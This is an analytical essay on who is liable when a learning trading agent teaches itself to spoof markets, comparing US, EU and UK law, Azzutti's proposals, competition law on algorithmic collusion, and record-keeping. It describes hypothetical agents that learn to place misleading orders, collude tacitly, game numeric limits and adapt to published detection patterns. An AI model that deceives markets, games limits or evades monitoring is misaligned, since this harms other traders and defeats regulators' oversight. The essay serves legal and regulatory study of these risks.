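The CFTC notes that fake orders in the closing period can violate both the second and the third ban, so the agent's orders might be easier to punish in the last minutes of the day than at noon. Courts usually define recklessness as falling so far below ordinary care that the person must almost certainly have been aware of it. A firm that released its agent after the agent failed a test for manipulation would come close to meeting that definition, while a firm that ran a sensible test and missed the pattern would not.

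Separate US laws govern share trading, and liability under them also depends on state of mind. One bans trades made for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. A broader anti-fraud rule covers both deliberate and reckless deception.

### Misleading effects in EU and UK law

Article 15 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) bans market manipulation without mentioning intent. Under Article 12, manipulation includes an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. Article 12 explicitly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. The agent's fake orders fit this definition from the first day, and the firm is the "person" who placed them, because the regulation also applies to companies.

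The firm could escape liability by showing both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed a market practice a regulator has formally accepted, but it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting spoofing.

Under Article 12, someone who spreads misleading information is liable only if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was misleading. If an agent writes deceptive social media posts, a regulator would have to ask what the firm should have known about them. This knowledge requirement does not apply to trading that manipulates a benchmark.

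Article 12 also applies to individuals who "participate in the decision to carry out activities" for a company, as far as national law allows. For a hand-written algorithm, that could be whoever approved the strategy. In the hypothetical case, people chose the reward and approved the release, but nobody decided to spoof. A regulator would have to argue that approving the release counts as participating in the decision.

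The UK kept almost the same definition after leaving the EU. According to the FCA's *MAR 1.2 Market Abuse* (2021), a person need not "have intended to commit market abuse".

Criminal law is narrower. An EU directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), requires member states to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". The directive also leaves out the words "or is likely to give", so its minimum definition covers only signals that actually mislead. Member states may go further. In the UK, the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to create a misleading impression of a market only if the person intends to create that impression.

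| Law | 1–14 March, when nobody knows | 15–20 March, when the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Probably no violation | Arguable |
| EU and UK administrative rules | Firm probably liable | Firm liable, with a stronger case for a heavy fine |
| EU and UK criminal law | Probably no crime | Arguable |

Administrative liability can still be expensive, because EU countries must allow maximum fines of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for market manipulation by a company.

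### Four degrees of human involvement

The legal scholar Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, sorts cases into four scenarios according to the part that people play.

| Scenario | Example | Who is the obvious target? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is a victim | A rival misleads the agent or corrupts its training data | The attacker |
| Unintended consequences | Knight Capital's faulty installation of code | The firm, for poor controls |
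| Conscious misuse | A firm builds an algorithm to manipulate closing prices | The firm and the people who built it |
| Autonomous misconduct | An agent trained for profit learns to spoof | Unclear |

Azzutti illustrates conscious misuse with the trading firm Athena Capital, which used an algorithm called Gravy to manipulate closing prices on Nasdaq in the second half of 2009. Athena later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. The fourth scenario is the hardest for regulators because the agent finds a way to manipulate the market regardless of anyone's intent, and its users may be unable to explain the manipulation.

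The scenarios fit moments in a case better than whole cases. The hypothetical agent's case starts in the fourth scenario but moves into the third if the firm keeps the agent running after 15 March because it makes money. A supposed victim can also share the blame if it left its agent easy to attack. Investigators therefore need to establish what each person knew at each date before they can say which scenario applies.

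### The argument that intent-based law will fail

Michael Barr and co-authors argue that agents like this one expose a gap in manipulation law. In their working paper *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, simulated agents learned to manipulate a benchmark. A law that requires intent depends on a person having chosen the manipulative strategy. If a program finds the strategy while pursuing an ordinary goal, there may be no person who had the required intent, and the program cannot be a defendant. Traders can then lose money without anyone having broken the law. Azzutti reports that Barr and co-authors would therefore define manipulation by its effects, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

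Such a gap could also discourage firms from testing their agents for spoofing, because a firm that finds some has acquired knowledge that a prosecutor can use. The US ban on spoofing does not cover recklessness, so it gives firms little reason to check.

Azzutti agrees that the definition should focus on harm. One version Azzutti discusses would treat trading as manipulative if it puts pressure on prices without adequate information to justify it. Firms could then build measurable boundaries into their agents, and victims could calculate their losses more easily.

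But this definition would also cover honest trades. Suppose a pension fund sells 60,000 shares to pay pensions, and the price falls 1% before recovering. The fund had no information about the company, so under this definition its sale put unjustified pressure on the price. The law would need an exception for investors who sell because they need cash, and deciding who qualifies would again require judging the purpose of a trade. Azzutti acknowledges that regulators would have to specify what counts as adequate information and how to measure harm, which would be difficult.

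A learning agent could also exploit a numerical limit by staying just under it. If the law banned fake orders that move the price by more than €0.03, an agent trained to respect that limit could learn to move the price by €0.029 many times a day. A regulator would need to look at the total effect of the trading as well as each sequence of orders.

### Layered liability

Azzutti's second proposal divides liability into layers. It would treat the AI's trading as the firm's own action rather than punish the AI itself, which owns nothing and cannot pay a fine. The criminal layer would cover serious cases in which the firm acted intentionally or recklessly. The administrative layer would make the firm strictly liable for manipulation, even if it took every precaution. Insurance or an industry fund could compensate victims. Exchanges that neglected their duties to police algorithms would share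 the liability.

In the criminal layer, the firm would have to show that it had not been reckless. Azzutti imagines three responses to an accusation. One firm reports its own failure and cooperates. Another insists that it took proper care, for which it has to produce evidence. A third cannot explain its agent's behaviour, which Azzutti would treat as sufficient proof of recklessness.

The treatment of the third firm goes too far. Nobody can fully explain a large neural network, so almost any firm using one would risk a criminal conviction after an accident. Requiring defendants to disprove recklessness is also hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. A better test would be whether the firm ran reasonable checks and acted on the results, which it can do without explaining every order.

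Strict administrative liability is easier to defend, but it encourages care only if regulators catch enough cases. Suppose a manipulation test costs €100,000 and cuts the chance that an agent spoofs from 10% to 2%. If the fine is €5 million and regulators detect half of all cases, the test saves the firm 0.08 × 0.5 × €5 million, or €200,000, in expected fines. If regulators detect only 5% of cases, the test saves €20,000, and a firm that cares only about profit will skip it. Azzutti also suggests capping fines for unintentional manipulation, perhaps by taking back only the profit. If that profit is €250,000, the test saves €10,000 even when regulators detect half the cases.

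Private investigators might help detect more market manipulation. In *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, Azzutti (2022) proposed "bounty-hunters" who would help public authorities enforce the ban on market manipulation. They would have a strong incentive to look for it, but would need order data that outsiders rarely have.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl want to combine it with duties that cover an AI system's whole life and are proportionate to the risks of each use. For the spoofing agent, this could mean checking the reward during design and testing for manipulation before release and again after retraining. An agent that only splits client orders would need less scrutiny than one that chooses its own trades.

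### The case that existing duties are enough

Firms can argue that the law already holds them responsible without proof of intent. RTS 6 and the US market access rule require testing, limits and supervision, and regulators punish firms that fail to provide them. Regulators did not have to decide what an algorithm intended in the Knight Capital or Citigroup cases. Knight paid the SEC a $12 million penalty although nobody at the firm intended to flood the market with orders. The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million for the weaknesses behind its mistaken basket.

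Individuals can also be held responsible for these duties. RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise every new trading algorithm and every substantial update. In the UK, the FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job. In the hypothetical case, even though nobody intended the spoofing, the manager who approved the release might have to explain whether they had asked if the agent could spoof, and who was responsible for reading alerts between 1 and 15 March.

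US derivatives law includes a separate duty to supervise diligently, which does not depend on intent either. But it applies only to firms registered with the CFTC, and some firms that trade only their own money do not have to register.

New rules could also do harm. If every retrained agent needed an outside audit costing €200,000, a large bank could pay for monthly updates, but a small market maker might afford only one a year. The small firm would trade with an outdated policy, buy the same agent as its rivals or leave the market. Fewer and more similar agents would make a joint sell-off more likely. Agents that lower clients' trading costs would also become more expensive to run.

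The case for relying on existing duties is strong for careless firms but weaker for a firm that tested its agent properly and still released one that spoofs. That firm remains liable for the misleading orders in the EU and UK. It probably is not liable under the US spoofing ban, and a regulator might find no failure of supervision to punish. Barr and co-authors have therefore identified a real gap, but mainly in US law and in criminal law. The US could narrow it without redefining manipulation by extending the spoofing ban to reckless conduct, which it already prohibits in closing-period trading.

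A duty to supervise also has to be specific enough to influence what firms do. The FCA's 2025 review found that some firms leave it to post-trade surveillance to detect misconduct. Regulators could address this without a new law by stating that testing a learning agent includes checking whether it manipulates the market.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law handles learned collusion less well. The US Sherman Act bans a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy" that restrains trade, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The EU treaty bans agreements between companies and "concerted practices", a term the EU's Court of Justice applies when companies knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. UK law uses similar wording.

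Suppose two market-making agents from different firms learn to punish each other for quoting narrow spreads. The agents exchange no messages and the firms have never spoken, so there is probably no agreement or concerted practice. That would not necessarily change if the firms discovered the pattern, because a firm that independently keeps a profitable wide spread still has no agreement with its rival. Spoofing is different because the law requires intent, which a firm may acquire by knowingly keeping a spoofing agent running.

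The result can change if the firms' managers agree to release agents that avoid undercutting each other, because the agents are then carrying out an ordinary cartel. A common supplier is a less obvious link between firms. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement would stop the software from basing its recommendations on competing landlords' current confidential data. Trading firms that feed their private order data into one supplier's agent can expect similar scrutiny.

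EU manipulation law offers another possible route. Article 12 (EUR-Lex) also covers trading that secures a price "at an abnormal or artificial level", without requiring an agreement. A regulator could try to apply this definition to agents that hold spreads wide. But each firm would reply that its quotes were genuine offers, and the regulator would have to show what the competitive spread should have been. A related example in Article 12, on securing a dominant position, refers to "persons acting in collaboration", which brings back much of the difficulty of proving an agreement.

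Goldstein's argument for judging outcomes supports closing this gap. But high profits and wide spreads have many innocent causes. An agent may have abandoned narrow spreads after a few unlucky trades, without cooperating with anyone, and a ban on wide spreads would force market makers to take too much risk. Harrington has proposed banning particular kinds of pricing algorithm instead. An investigator could then test in a simulator, as a firm can, whether an agent punishes rivals for competing. This is more promising than a limit on profits, though the result would depend on the simulated market the investigator chose.

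### The AI Act and recent decisions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. The Act's high-risk duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight therefore generally don't apply to trading agents. Financial rules such as RTS 6 impose many similar duties. Azzutti and colleagues used the Act, then still a proposal, as a model for separate rules on AI trading.

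The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. According to Azzutti, a company that broke the AI Act's requirements would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would probably have helped few victims of a spoofing agent anyway, because trading is not on the Act's high-risk list.

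For trading itself, European regulators have mostly clarified existing duties. The FCA's 2025 review and ESMA's 2026 briefing cover how firms should test and control algorithms, but neither creates a new kind of liability for learning agents.

The UK has extended its effects-based approach to cryptoassets. *The UK Market Abuse Regime for Cryptoassets (“MARC”)*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the FCA's final rules, explains that the new regime is civil only and does not require intent. It applies to cryptoassets on UK trading platforms even if the misconduct takes place abroad. A firm in Singapore could therefore be liable in the UK if its cryptocurrency trading agent taught itself to spoof.

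### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators have to find misconduct before they can apply any legal test to it. US agencies already use AI to monitor markets, or plan to. Azzutti suggests that they combine machine learning with simulated markets. A regulator could recreate the market in which the agent placed its orders and estimate how other traders would have behaved without them. If the orders regularly misled others and made the firm money, and the firm could not credibly explain them, Azzutti thinks this could justify at least administrative liability.

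This method needs records of every order, including cancelled ones, because regulators cannot tell from completed trades alone who posted the fake bids. Some of that data stays with firms and exchanges, and no authority monitors all EU markets together. Azzutti proposes that supervisors collect standardised data directly instead of waiting for firms to submit it. Confirmed cases of spoofing are also scarce, so a regulator may have to train its detector on invented examples, which may not resemble what a learning agent does.

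A regulator's model can be as opaque as the agent it is used to examine. EU authorities have to give reasons for their decisions, so a high score from a neural network is not enough to justify a case against a firm. Investigators can use the score to choose which orders to examine, then base the accusation on the orders themselves. If regulators publish the exact pattern that triggers an investigation, firms and their agents may adapt to it.

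Firms must also look for misconduct. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires those who professionally arrange or execute trades to report suspicious orders "without delay" once they have a reasonable suspicion. ESMA interprets this to include firms that trade on their own account. In the hypothetical case, the firm should report its agent's orders soon after the compliance officer confirms the pattern on 15 March.

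### Records that show care

A firm that says it acted carefully needs evidence recorded at the time, because nobody can reconstruct the firm's decisions from the trained network. EU rules already require high-frequency traders to keep time-stamped records of their orders and cancellations for five years, but those records don't show what the firm knew.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
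|---|---|---|
| Reward | Every version, with the score it gives to spoofing and other unwanted strategies | What the firm asked the agent to do |
| Training data | The data, the simulator and the types of trader in it | Whether the agent could have learned to mislead others |
| Tests | All results, including failures and rejected versions | What the firm knew at release |
| Changes | The exact network, its release date and who approved it | Which policy sent a given order |
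| Alerts | When the system raised each one, who read it and why they closed it | When the firm knew or should have known |
| Interventions | Who stopped, limited or restarted the agent, and on what evidence | Whether the firm acted in time |

The firm should also store the inputs behind each order. An agent that sends 50 orders a second and uses 300 inputs of four bytes each would produce about 1.8 gigabytes a day, or 2.3 terabytes in five years of trading, which fits on a single hard disk. With the inputs and the exact frozen network, an investigator can rerun any decision and change one input to see what the agent would have done. If the agent keeps learning while it trades, the firm also needs a copy of the network after every update.

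These records can hurt the firm as well as help it. Suppose a test showed that most of the agent's profit disappeared when other traders could not see its waiting orders. The record of that test supports the firm's claim of care if the firm investigated and found a legitimate explanation, but it is evidence of recklessness if a manager released the agent without asking why. Regulators should therefore treat missing tests at least as severely as bad results that a firm ignored, or firms will learn to avoid keeping records.

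The trading desk should not be able to edit the records. A compliance or audit team can keep automatically time-stamped copies, including the reasons for decisions that later turned out to be wrong. In the EU, good records do not excuse misleading orders, but when authorities set a penalty, they must consider the firm's degree of responsibility, its cooperation and its steps to prevent a repetition.

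In the hypothetical case, the records for 1 to 14 March might show that the firm tested for spoofing, found none and reviewed its alerts on a reasonable schedule. The five days after 15 March are much harder to defend. Unless the records give a good reason for the delay, they show that the firm knew its agent was spoofing and let it continue.
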